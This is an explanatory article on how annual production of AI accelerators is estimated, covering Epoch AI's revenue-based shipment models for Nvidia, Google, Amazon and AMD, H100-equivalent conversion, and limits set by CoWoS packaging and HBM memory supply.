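# Annual production of AI accelerators and its growth

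## How AI accelerators are made and counted

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor that specialises in the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. This arithmetic consists of vast numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done in parallel. Nvidia designs the best-known accelerators, which it calls GPUs because they descend from graphics processing units. Google designs the TPU (tensor processing unit), Amazon the Trainium and the older Inferentia, AMD the Instinct series, and Huawei the Ascend. Together, these five companies had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of the computing capacity.

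Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, produces many of the public figures. Chip designers seldom disclose how many chips they sell, so these figures are estimates based on revenue, prices, analysts' reports and occasional remarks by chief executives. The count itself is also ambiguous, because "annual production" can refer to several different events in the life of a chip, and a chip can be anything from a $3,000 part to a $40,000 one.

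### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia takes a year or longer to design an accelerator, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. It has no factory to make the chips, so it sends the design files to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC builds many copies of the design at once on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. Cutting up the wafer produces dozens of usable logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. In the methodology of its dataset on chip components, Epoch AI puts the typical yield, the share of dies that pass their tests, at 50–85%, with larger dies failing more often.

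The logic die needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so the accelerator also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips made mostly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the two in a packaging process called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), which mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between them. A package that fails at this stage is scrapped along with its logic dies and memory. The remaining packages go through final assembly and testing, after which Nvidia can sell them as finished accelerators.

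Epoch has to assume how long these steps take. Its central assumption is that an accelerator is sold ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished (with a range of 8 to 14 weeks) and eight weeks after HBM and packaging capacity are used (8 to 16 for HBM, 6 to 10 for CoWoS). The ten weeks exclude the time the wafer spends in the factory. Epoch counts from the day the wafer leaves because it infers wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, which also follows shipments.

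If Nvidia sells an accelerator on 15 May, these assumptions imply that TSMC finished its logic wafer around 6 March and began packaging it around 20 March. The sale is therefore counted in the second quarter and the inputs in the first. Across a whole quarter's sales, Epoch assigns 77% (ten thirteenths) of the logic and two-thirds of the HBM and packaging to the previous quarter. This shift matters more when the industry is growing fast, because more chips are then in the pipeline at the end of a year than at the start, so a count of chips produced will tend to exceed a count of chips shipped in the same year.

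Some chips remain unsold for much longer than ten weeks after production. Epoch cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. Earlier that year, new American export restrictions left Nvidia with unsold H20s, a weaker model for the Chinese market, and it wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing that sum by the H20's bill of materials gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips. TSMC had used wafers, memory and packaging capacity to make all of these H200s and H20s, but none would appear in a count based on sales.

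Chips can also ship before their revenue is recorded. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recently started shipping its Rubin generation but had recognised no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Estimates based on revenue will miss such chips at first.

The last step is installation, which requires a server, a rack, a building and a supply of electricity, and a delivered accelerator may wait for any of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of its annual figures, is meant to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not they have been switched on. In practice, the stage at which chips are counted varies slightly between designers. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the estimate for Google covers TPUs that its partner Broadcom has had manufactured, some of which may not yet be running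 in a Google data centre. Estimating the computing power available to a particular company requires a further correction. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a delay between the date Nvidia books a sale and the date OpenAI can use the chips.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Accelerators differ so much in power that adding them up one by one tells us little about computing capacity. Epoch's remedy is to express each chip as a multiple of the Nvidia H100:

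H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

"8-bit" means each number is stored in eight binary digits, as either an integer (INT8) or a floating-point number (FP8). "Dense" means the rating excludes any speedup from skipping zeros, a shortcut that lets manufacturers advertise higher speeds. The H100's rating is about 1,980 trillion operations per second. Google's old TPU v3 performs 123 trillion, so it counts as 0.06 H100e. The recent TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

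Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit arithmetic because the major laboratories now use it widely, both to train models and to run finished ones (inference). The choice of bit width usually has little effect on the ratio between two chips' speeds, because halving the width of the numbers tends to double the speed of any chip. Epoch therefore doubles the 16-bit rating of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has no published 8-bit rating.

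The larger weakness is that peak arithmetic is only part of what makes an accelerator useful. A chip with too little memory, or with slow links to its neighbours, spends part of its time waiting for data. Epoch's conversion treats Nvidia's H200 and H100 as identical, although the H200 has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB. It also rates both the B300 and the B200 at 2.5 H100e, although the B300 has 288 GB and the B200 has 192 GB. Ratings in operations per second also leave out the work of programming the chip. Intel's Gaudi accelerator, for example, needs special programming before it will run generative models, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's GPU shipment volume last year was exposed* (2024).

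These omissions can be large. In November 2026 Epoch published an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for "agentic" inference, meaning running models as agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100e is still the better unit for a long series across many designers because it requires only one published specification per chip. But it measures only arithmetic, so it probably understates how much more useful recent chips have become for agentic inference.

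The figures for 2023 show how much the conversion can change the count. The table shows sums of the quarterly medians for Nvidia and Google that Epoch AI published in January 2026.

| Chip | Units, 2023 | H100e per chip | H100e, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 889,207 | 1.00 | 889,207 |
| Nvidia H800 (H100 variant for China) | 116,423 | 1.00 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 286,053 | 0.32 | 90,192 |
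| **All Nvidia** | **1,291,683** | **0.85** | **1,095,822** |
| TPU v5e | 795,771 | 0.20 | 158,027 |
| TPU v4 | 196,072 | 0.14 | 27,245 |
| TPU v5p | 14,605 | 0.46 | 6,775 |
| TPU v4i | 9,661 | 0.07 | 673 |
| **All TPUs** | **1,016,109** | **0.19** | **192,720** |

Google was not far behind in number of chips, with 44% of the combined total, but it had 15% of the computing power. The gap is due to the v5e, a small chip that cost Google around $2,700 at a time when an H100 sold for ten times as much. Units are the right measure of how many packages had to pass through the production line, while a measure like H100e is needed to estimate how much AI the year's output could train or run.

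The table gives its figures much more precisely than they are known. Epoch leaves its medians unrounded because they add up slightly more accurately that way, but its 90% interval for H100 shipments in the last quarter of 2023 runs from 356,000 to 501,000. The table also falls short of a world total because Epoch's series for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024.

### Which chips a count includes

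The semiconductor research firm TechInsights told the trade magazine CRN that in 2023 Nvidia shipped 3.8 million data-centre GPUs, Google shipped 2 million TPUs, and all other designers of data-centre accelerators together shipped 500,000 (*Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year*). Data Center Dynamics gives the Nvidia figure more exactly as 3.76 million, which is 2.9 times Epoch's 1.29 million for the same year.

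The two estimates have similar revenue figures but count different products. TechInsights put Nvidia's revenue from data-centre GPUs at $36.2 billion, according to Wallstreetcn, and You and colleagues start from the $38.9 billion of data-centre computing revenue that Nvidia reported for the fiscal year ending in January 2024. TechInsights counted data-centre GPUs in general, while Epoch counts only Nvidia's flagship AI models, which in 2023 meant the A100, the H100 and their Chinese variants. Epoch leaves out gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars, and it rounds the sales of lesser data-centre cards such as the L40 down to zero.

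The news reports do not list the models in the TechInsights figure, but $36.2 billion over 3.76 million units averages about $9,600 each. That is less than the $10,000 to $15,000 that You and colleagues assume for an A100, the cheapest of the flagships, and about a third of their 2023 price for an H100. A large share of the 3.76 million must therefore have been cheaper cards. As a rough check, Epoch's 1.29 million flagships would have cost about $29 billion at the reference prices in its table. That leaves $7 billion for the other 2.5 million units, or somewhat under $3,000 each, which is a plausible price for a modest data-centre card.

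Epoch's narrower count is more useful for estimating how much frontier AI capacity the world is adding. But it can overstate the number of H100s, because a model that divides revenue by the price of a flagship counts money spent on L40s as H100 sales. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, which at Epoch's H100 price would add between 65,000 and 100,000 nonexistent H100s to that year's count.

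Measured growth also depends on which chips are counted and whether the measure is units or computing power. TechInsights counted 42% more Nvidia shipments in 2023 than in 2022. Epoch counted somewhat more than 50% more flagship units, with about four times the total computing power. All three figures can be correct, because Nvidia's customers were moving from cheap cards to expensive ones and from the A100 to the much faster H100.

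The gap between the TPU estimates, 2 million against Epoch's 1.0 million, is harder to explain. The upper ends of Epoch's quarterly intervals add up to only 1.4 million. Both organisations inferred their figures partly from Broadcom's revenue, and they seem to disagree on the number. Company statements also need careful reading, since Nvidia now counts the two dies in a Blackwell package as two GPUs.

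### Yearly shipments and the installed stock

TechInsights also found that Google had the largest installed base of AI accelerators in 2023, TechSpot reported, although Nvidia shipped nearly twice as many chips that year. An installed base includes chips delivered in earlier years and is counted by who holds them, and Nvidia's chips go to many buyers. The figure of 20 million accelerators by late 2025 also counts chips accumulated over several years, not annual output.

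The two quantities have a simple relation when growth is steady. Suppose that shipments grow by a factor *g* every year and that no chip ever retires. If this year's shipments are *S*, last year's were *S*/*g*, those of the year before *S*/*g*², and so on back. The sum of the series is

stock = *S* ÷ (1 − 1/*g*)

and the latest year's share of the stock is therefore 1 − 1/*g*. At 2.5x a year, close to the recent pace in H100e, that share is 1 − 0.4, or 60%. The year before contributes 24%, the one before that just under 10%, and all earlier years together about 6%.

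Epoch's January 2026 table is close to this. Its entries for 2025 add up to 11.2 million H100e, or 62% of the 18.1 million recorded from 2022 onwards, although they cover only part of the last quarter. Growth has not been perfectly steady, so stock and shipments have grown at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while newly installed capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. A tripling means that two-thirds of the capacity in place at the end of 2025 was added that year.

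The assumption that no accelerators retire is false, but it causes little error with the stock growing 2.5x a year. You et al. estimate that a chip typically lasts three to six years. If every accelerator failed after four years, the stock would be smaller by 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. If every one failed after three, it would be 6.4% smaller. Retirement would matter much more if growth were slower. At 1.3x a year, a four-year life would remove about a third of the stock.

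## Estimating shipments by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD

Epoch AI estimates chip shipments from revenue wherever it can. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the same calculation to Nvidia, Google and AMD:

units of a chip = AI chip revenue × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ its average selling price

The quality of these inputs varies by company. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware and gives considerable detail about which chips brought it in. Google buys TPUs through Broadcom, whose accounts combine revenue from several customers. AMD reports revenue from its accelerators and server processors together. Amazon rents out the use of its chips instead of selling them, so Epoch can't estimate their number from chip sales and has to use another method.

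### Nvidia

Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into compute and networking (the cables and switches that connect chips). Epoch AI starts with compute, which has made up 80–85% of the total in recent years, and treats 95–99% of it as hardware. It then uses remarks from earnings calls to split each quarter's hardware revenue among chip models. In the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, the new Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion. Epoch estimates that the main Blackwell chip of the time sold for $33,000 to $42,000, which implies about 300,000 chips. If they were spread evenly over the quarter, about 70% of them, or 210,000, would fall in 2024, close to the 201,000 in Epoch's January 2026 table.

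Price is the least reliable input, because Nvidia sells its chips in several forms. Most Blackwell GPUs go into racks of 72, and part of a rack's price counts as networking revenue. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the price of a rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimated it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Epoch's range allows for the networking share.

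Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, provided a rare test of the method when he disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. The Blackwell figure counts dies, and each accelerator contains two, so it represents 3 million accelerators. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total was only 2% too low, but its Blackwell count was 15% too low.

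Rounding does not explain the Blackwell gap, since 2.54 million packages would be about 5 million dies. Epoch may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers account for about $8 billion, which is the price of some 200,000 Blackwells and would close nearly half the gap. The rest would close if Blackwell prices were about 8% lower than Epoch assumed. This is plausible, because Epoch priced every Blackwell as part of a rack system, and chips sold in other forms are slightly cheaper.

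The estimated number of Hopper chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch's revenue split implies $126 billion of Hopper sales outside China, which is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Huang's figures of 4 million chips and $100 billion in revenue imply a price of $25,000, so applying his price to Epoch's revenue gives a million more chips than he reported. Server parts, software, lesser cards such as the L40 or heavy rounding could account for the $26 billion difference in revenue. SemiAnalysis's 2024 price of $24,000 would widen the gap between the chip counts.

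Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a bug that had made its 2024–2025 prices higher than intended. Correcting the bug pushed the Hopper count above Huang's figure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, and the count ended up almost where it had been. The close match for Hopper is therefore partly a result of this adjustment, and Blackwell is the fairer test of Epoch's estimates.

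The newest evidence for 2026 is Nvidia's report for the quarter ending on 25 October. Data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. The Rubin generation brought in revenue for the first time, which came to $20 billion according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

Epoch's method gives a rough unit count for this quarter. Data-centre revenue excluding Rubin was $87.6 billion. If 80% of that was compute, Nvidia sold about $70 billion of older chips, presumably nearly all Blackwells. At $43,000 each, Epoch's price for a B300, that is 1.6 million chips, or 1.4 million to 1.8 million across Epoch's price range. Epoch's table lists 888,000 Blackwells for the third quarter of 2025. Applying the same 80% to Rubin revenue gives $16 billion, which would be 370,000 chips at the B300's price or 190,000 at twice that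 price. In total, Nvidia probably shipped around 1.9 million accelerators in the quarter. The count would be lower if networking's share of revenue has grown or if prices have risen since 2025.

Rubin arrived later than some analysts had expected. JP Morgan forecast shipments of 5.7 million Rubins and only 1.8 million Blackwells for 2026, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025*. By April 2026, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) forecast that Blackwell would make up 71% of the year's high-end shipments. Nvidia's fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 contains an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so the company's forecast of $130 billion in total revenue is a 12% increase over the third quarter but only about 4% per week.

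### Google

Broadcom's accounts combine Google's spending on TPUs with revenue from other business. Broadcom had AI semiconductor revenue of $20 billion in fiscal 2025. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom chips and the rest from networking. Epoch AI attributes roughly 90% of the custom chip revenue, or about $12 billion, to Google. The 2024 figure of $7 billion to $7.5 billion is more certain because Meta, the other main customer, disclosed that it had spent $987 million with Broadcom. Meta had to report this because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board.

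Nobody publishes a TPU price either, so Epoch builds one from the bill of materials. It adds up the logic die, memory, packaging and the remaining parts and assembly, then allows for Broadcom's gross margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

The TPU v7, also called Ironwood, costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 to make. At a cost of $5,000 and a margin of 60%, Google would pay $12,500 per chip. The price would be $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at 65%. Epoch's median estimate is $12,000, which agrees with a report in The Information. One research firm estimated a price of $8,000, though its prices for three earlier TPUs closely matched Epoch's. At $8,000, the same revenue would imply 50% more chips than at Epoch's median.

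The mix of models affects the estimated computing power of TPUs more than their estimated number. In January 2026, on expert advice, Epoch raised its estimate of how quickly Google switches production to new models. This and a small change to margins raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

The latest estimate, from You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, is that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Units rose by about 65% from the previous quarter and computing power doubled, so the average chip became 2 ÷ 1.65 = 1.21 times as powerful, rising from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5. A v7 is rated at 2.3, so the shipments probably included some faster chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* supports this, reporting that Broadcom began production shipments of the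 TPU 8i during its fiscal quarter ending in early August and that Tan called that chip at least comparable to Rubin.

Broadcom's revenue for that fiscal quarter gives a similar count. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts AI semiconductor revenue at $16.7 billion. If 65–70% of this came from custom chips, and 78% of that from Google's, as HSBC forecast for 2026, Broadcom's revenue from Google's chips was $8.5 billion to $9.1 billion. At $12,000 per chip, that is 710,000 to 760,000 TPUs.

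Nearly all of Google's growth from a year earlier came from better chips. Epoch's January table lists 781,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2025, almost as many as in 2026, but they amounted to only 0.8 million H100e. Most of the 2025 chips were v6e, which cost Google about a third as much as a v7.

This makes some forecasts of TPU units for 2026 look high. An expert interviewed for Third Bridge's *Google* expected Google to deploy 2 million to 3 million. Peddie reports in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that production forecasts had risen from about 2 million to about 4 million, and Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* gives 4.3 million. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis saw large upward revisions to 2026 orders after Google planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. You's figures imply about 1.3 million for the second and third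 quarters together, so Broadcom would have to ship 2.7 million in the other two quarters to reach 4 million. The range of 2 million to 3 million fits these figures better, at least for Broadcom's shipments.

Broadcom is no longer Google's only TPU supplier. It has acknowledged that it will not receive every TPU order, and MediaTek and Marvell now compete for orders, according to DIGITIMES's *Google TPU訂單大搬風 聯發科、Marvell、博通三分天下* (2026). The estimate of 800,000 covers Broadcom's shipments, so it excludes any TPUs supplied through MediaTek, which some of the higher forecasts may include.

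Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue will also become harder to estimate. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan said he expected production for OpenAI and shipments to two further customers to begin in late 2026, and a large order for Meta to follow in the second half of 2027.

### Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

Epoch first estimated Amazon's output from buildings. Project Rainier, Amazon's data-centre programme for Anthropic, includes large sites in Indiana and Mississippi. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch estimated that the two sites held about 714,000 and 320,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To get from these sites to all of Amazon's Trainium2s, it had to make two more estimates:

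total = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

Epoch AI estimates the first share at 70–85% and the second at 60–90%. The midpoints imply a total of 1.8 million, and Epoch's full simulation gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Epoch's original estimate from this kind of evidence, published in January 2026, was higher, at 2.5 million. In a note in the January table, Epoch said it was relatively confident that the total exceeded 2 million.

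In February 2026 Amazon announced that over 1.4 million Trainium2s had "landed", and in March Epoch cut its estimate to 1.4 million. If the site counts are right, the two sites held 74% of all Trainium2s, while the midpoints of Epoch's share estimates imply 58%. The satellite images gave a sound minimum of about a million chips. The error came from extrapolating to chips elsewhere, where a modest mistake in each share adds hundreds of thousands to the total. The correction lowers the January table's total for 2025 by about 0.6 million H100e.

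Epoch now puts Trainium2 deliveries at about 300,000 in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025, using SemiAnalysis's chart of relative production to divide the total between years. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley had forecast the same number for 2025 based on TSMC's packaging allocations. Estimates for Amazon's older chips conflict. SemiAnalysis's chart implies that about 200,000 were produced in 2024, while figures from the research firm Omdia imply about a million. Even a million would provide only around 20% of the computing power of Amazon's chips, since the older models are about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2.

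Trainium3 is the more important omission from Epoch's model. Amazon made the chip generally available in December 2025 and reported strong demand two months later, but did not disclose volumes. Morgan Stanley's early forecast was 180,000 chips for 2025. Epoch's estimate for Amazon is therefore probably too low, and the shortfall will have grown during 2026.

Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Most are probably the older MTIA 100 and 200, which each have a small fraction of an H100's computing power, so even several hundred thousand would add little to the total. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but has released too little information for a comparable estimate. Epoch AI judges that both companies produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. It estimates that all the designers missing from its database together account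 for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

### AMD

AMD reports one revenue figure for its whole data-centre division, which sells both Instinct accelerators and EPYC server processors. The best basis for an estimate is its disclosure that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Epoch assumes that AMD's main chip that year, the MI300X, sold for $10,000 to $15,000. Epoch's table for 2024 adds up to 480,000 accelerators (0.55 million H100e), including 325,000 MI300Xs.

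Another 110,000 were MI300As, which combine a processor and a GPU. This number looks doubtful. The only MI300A customer Epoch names is the El Capitan supercomputer, which received 44,500, mostly in the second and third quarters. According to Epoch's notes, sales then declined, but its table lists the largest shipments in the fourth quarter.

Epoch also had to estimate Instinct's revenue for 2025. It assigns Instinct 25–40% of data-centre revenue in the second quarter, or $0.8–1.3 billion, when export controls and weak demand for the MI325X hurt sales. For the first three quarters, the table lists 177,000 MI300Xs, 79,000 MI325Xs, 53,000 of the new MI350 series and a few thousand MI300As. The total of 313,000 is almost the same as in the same period of 2024, but computing power rose 37%, to 0.47 million H100e. If Instinct revenue for all of 2025 was about $7.2 billion, AMD would have shipped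 around 100,000 more accelerators in the last quarter at MI350 prices, bringing the year's total to a little over 400,000.

AMD's share of the four designers' H100e was about 5% in the first nine months of 2025. AMD has probably not taken much share from Nvidia since then. *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully* (Morgan, August 2026) suggested that AMD might not be taking any of Nvidia's share of AI systems.

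### Latest estimates by designer

The table compares the four designers from January to September 2025, the latest period that Epoch's January table fully covers for all of them. The Trainium2 figures include the March correction and assume deliveries were spread evenly over the second half of the year. Nvidia's newest figure comes from the rough calculation above.

| Designer | Units, Jan–Sep 2025 | H100e, Jan–Sep 2025 | Share of H100e | Newest figure | Uncertainty |
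|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.3 million | 6.0 million | 68% | About 1.9 million units, Aug–Oct 2026; Blackwell alone about 4 million H100e | About 15% either way for Blackwell in 2025; more for the 2026 figure |
| Google | 2.1 million | 1.9 million | 21% | About 800,000 units and 2 million H100e, Q3 2026 | About 25% either way for the v6e in 2025; 2026 figure covers Broadcom only |
| Amazon | 0.8 million | 0.5 million | 6% | 1.4 million Trainium2s delivered by early February 2026, about 0.9 million H100e | About 10% for the Trainium2 total; Trainium3 missing |
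| AMD | 0.3 million | 0.5 million | 5% | 114,000 units and 0.2 million H100e, Q3 2025 | 25–30% either way for the MI350X |

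## How packaging, memory and export controls limit output

These designers can ship only as many accelerators as their suppliers can provide parts for. In 2024 and 2025, the scarcest inputs were CoWoS packaging and HBM. Estimates of their supply give an upper limit on output and a partial check on shipment counts based on revenue.

### Packaging capacity

TSMC packages accelerators on wafers 300 mm across, so packaging demand depends on how many packages fit on each wafer:

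wafers needed = units ÷ (packages per wafer × yield)

Packaging yields have little room left to improve. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95–99% for the mature version of CoWoS and slightly less for the newer version that Nvidia uses for Blackwell. Yields had passed 98% by May 2026, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026).

Package size matters much more. Suppose the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable and each accelerator needs a square interposer 50 mm on a side. About 21 interposers fit on a wafer, but only about 12 fit if the side grows to 65.5 mm. At a yield of 98%, a million of the smaller packages require 49,000 wafers, and a million of the larger ones require 85,000.

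The larger square has about five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once (the "reticle" limit, about 858 mm²). TSMC already makes packages of this size in volume and is developing versions of 9 and 14 times the limit, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of the company's October earnings call. Even with no wasted space, a wafer could hold only five of the largest packages.

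Google's and Nvidia's chips show how much package size can affect output. In the first nine months of 2025, Google shipped almost two-thirds as many accelerators as Nvidia. But Epoch AI estimates that Google's chips used only 81,000 CoWoS wafers that year, against 377,000 for Nvidia's. Some of Nvidia's wafers went into chips it had not sold, but most of the gap arises because Google's packages are smaller.

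TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the monthly figures in the table come from analysts and supply-chain sources. The figures up to 2025 are the ranges Epoch AI uses. The later figures come mainly from Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which relays a July report by DIGITIMES. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes capacity rises steadily between year-ends.

| Year | Wafers per month at year-end | Wafers over the year |
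|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 0.3 million |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 0.65 million |
| 2026 | about 130,000 | 1.2 million |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | at least 2 million |

On these figures, TSMC can package nearly twice as many wafers in 2026 as in 2025. The expansion has also exceeded the plan, which was for 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. The bank Mizuho has raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) also gives 130,000, but this is weak confirmation because the reports may share the same supply-chain sources.

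The 2027 figure is less certain. Eastmoney describes 200,000 as a low target and reports hopes of 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027, while AsiaAI.FYI expects 260,000 only by 2028. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and that TSMC had not yet divided its orders among suppliers in July 2026. A machine ordered that month would arrive between February and April 2027 at the earliest.

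The extra capacity has not ended the shortage. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TSMC's outside packaging partners were also expanding, so TSMC's own capacity increasingly understates the world total.

In October TSMC was reportedly considering raising its CoWoS prices by up to 20% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). TSMC has not confirmed this. The increase would do little to reduce demand, because packaging is a small part of an accelerator's price. Epoch puts the more expensive type of CoWoS at $17,000 per wafer. Even with only 12 packages on a wafer, a 20% rise would add less than $300 to the cost of an accelerator that sells for around $40,000.

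### Memory supply

Demand for HBM depends on how much memory each accelerator carries. Epoch AI measures it in dollars and allows for the memory lost in failed packages:

HBM demand = units × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

A million Nvidia B300s, at 288 GB each, need 288 million GB of memory, which costs about $4.3 billion before losses at an assumed $15 per GB. A million H100s, at 80 GB each, need 80 million GB, which costs $1.2 billion at the same price. The B300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but only 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed, so the switch from the H100 to the B300 raised memory demand faster than it raised computing power measured in H100 equivalents.

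Micron put the world market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Memory was the largest cost in making an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that components for the four main US designers' chips cost $52.1 billion in 2025, including $31.5 billion for HBM, $8.3 billion for CoWoS packaging and $7 billion for logic.

In late October 2026, SK Hynix said that its HBM and ordinary memory were effectively sold out through 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, explains that "sold out" includes volumes still under negotiation. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that signed long-term agreements cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that the company expects the memory shortage to last through 2030.

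SK Hynix has already settled its HBM prices and volumes for 2027. Its new M15X factory should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and HBM4, the newest generation of memory, should overtake HBM3E in the fourth quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company plans much higher capital spending in 2027, including a first factory at Yongin. It will put up buildings early but install equipment only as demand requires, which limits its losses if the boom ends.

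Micron has contracts for most of its 2027 HBM supply at much higher prices than in 2026, and customers have committed to buy over 75% of its total output for that year. It expects memory to be scarcer in fiscal 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026). Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second. Most of the increase will pay for new factory buildings, which will add supply only from 2028.

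Samsung may now be the largest supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The research firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had passed SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 권 and 박.

Claims of a memory shortage may be exaggerated, because memory makers benefit when customers fear one and customers sometimes order more than they need during one. The supply contracts make these claims more credible. Micron's customers have committed $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits, and SK Hynix also takes deposits to ensure that planned purchases become firm orders.

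Designers can stretch a limited supply of HBM by putting less memory on each chip. SK Hynix said some customers were considering stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12, to get more stacks from the same amount of memory. Twelve million identical dies make a million 12-high stacks or 1.5 million 8-high ones, enough for 50% more accelerators with the same number of stacks each. 董 reports that the next generation, HBM4E, has more memory per die, which would offset much of the loss of capacity per stack. A forecast that assumes a fixed amount of memory per chip could therefore overstate how much HBM limits output.

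Rising prices also complicate estimates based on the size of the HBM market, because revenue in 2026 and 2027 will tend to grow faster than the number of gigabytes sold. At $30 per GB, $4.3 billion would buy memory for only half a million B300s. The assumption of $15 per GB is suitable only for chips made around 2025.

### How much of the supply US designers used

Epoch AI has built a model that estimates what share of each of these supplies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD use. It starts with their estimated shipments, adds chips that they built but did not sell, and assigns the inputs to the quarter in which factories used them. It then divides the amount of each input by its estimated supply.

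The four designers used 98% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to 84% by the last quarter of 2025 as TSMC added capacity. Their share of HBM rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 97% a year later. Nvidia alone bought 69% of the world's HBM in 2025, up from 46% in 2024. The four designers used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, because phones and ordinary processors need the same kinds of wafer.

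Judging by these figures, packaging was probably the main constraint at the start of 2025 and memory by the end. But a high share does not prove that an input limited production, and the two percentages measure different things. The CoWoS figure is a share of capacity, so 84% leaves at most 16% for other customers and idle machines. The HBM figure is a share of sales, so the four designers could have bought 97% of the HBM sold even if memory makers had been able to produce more.

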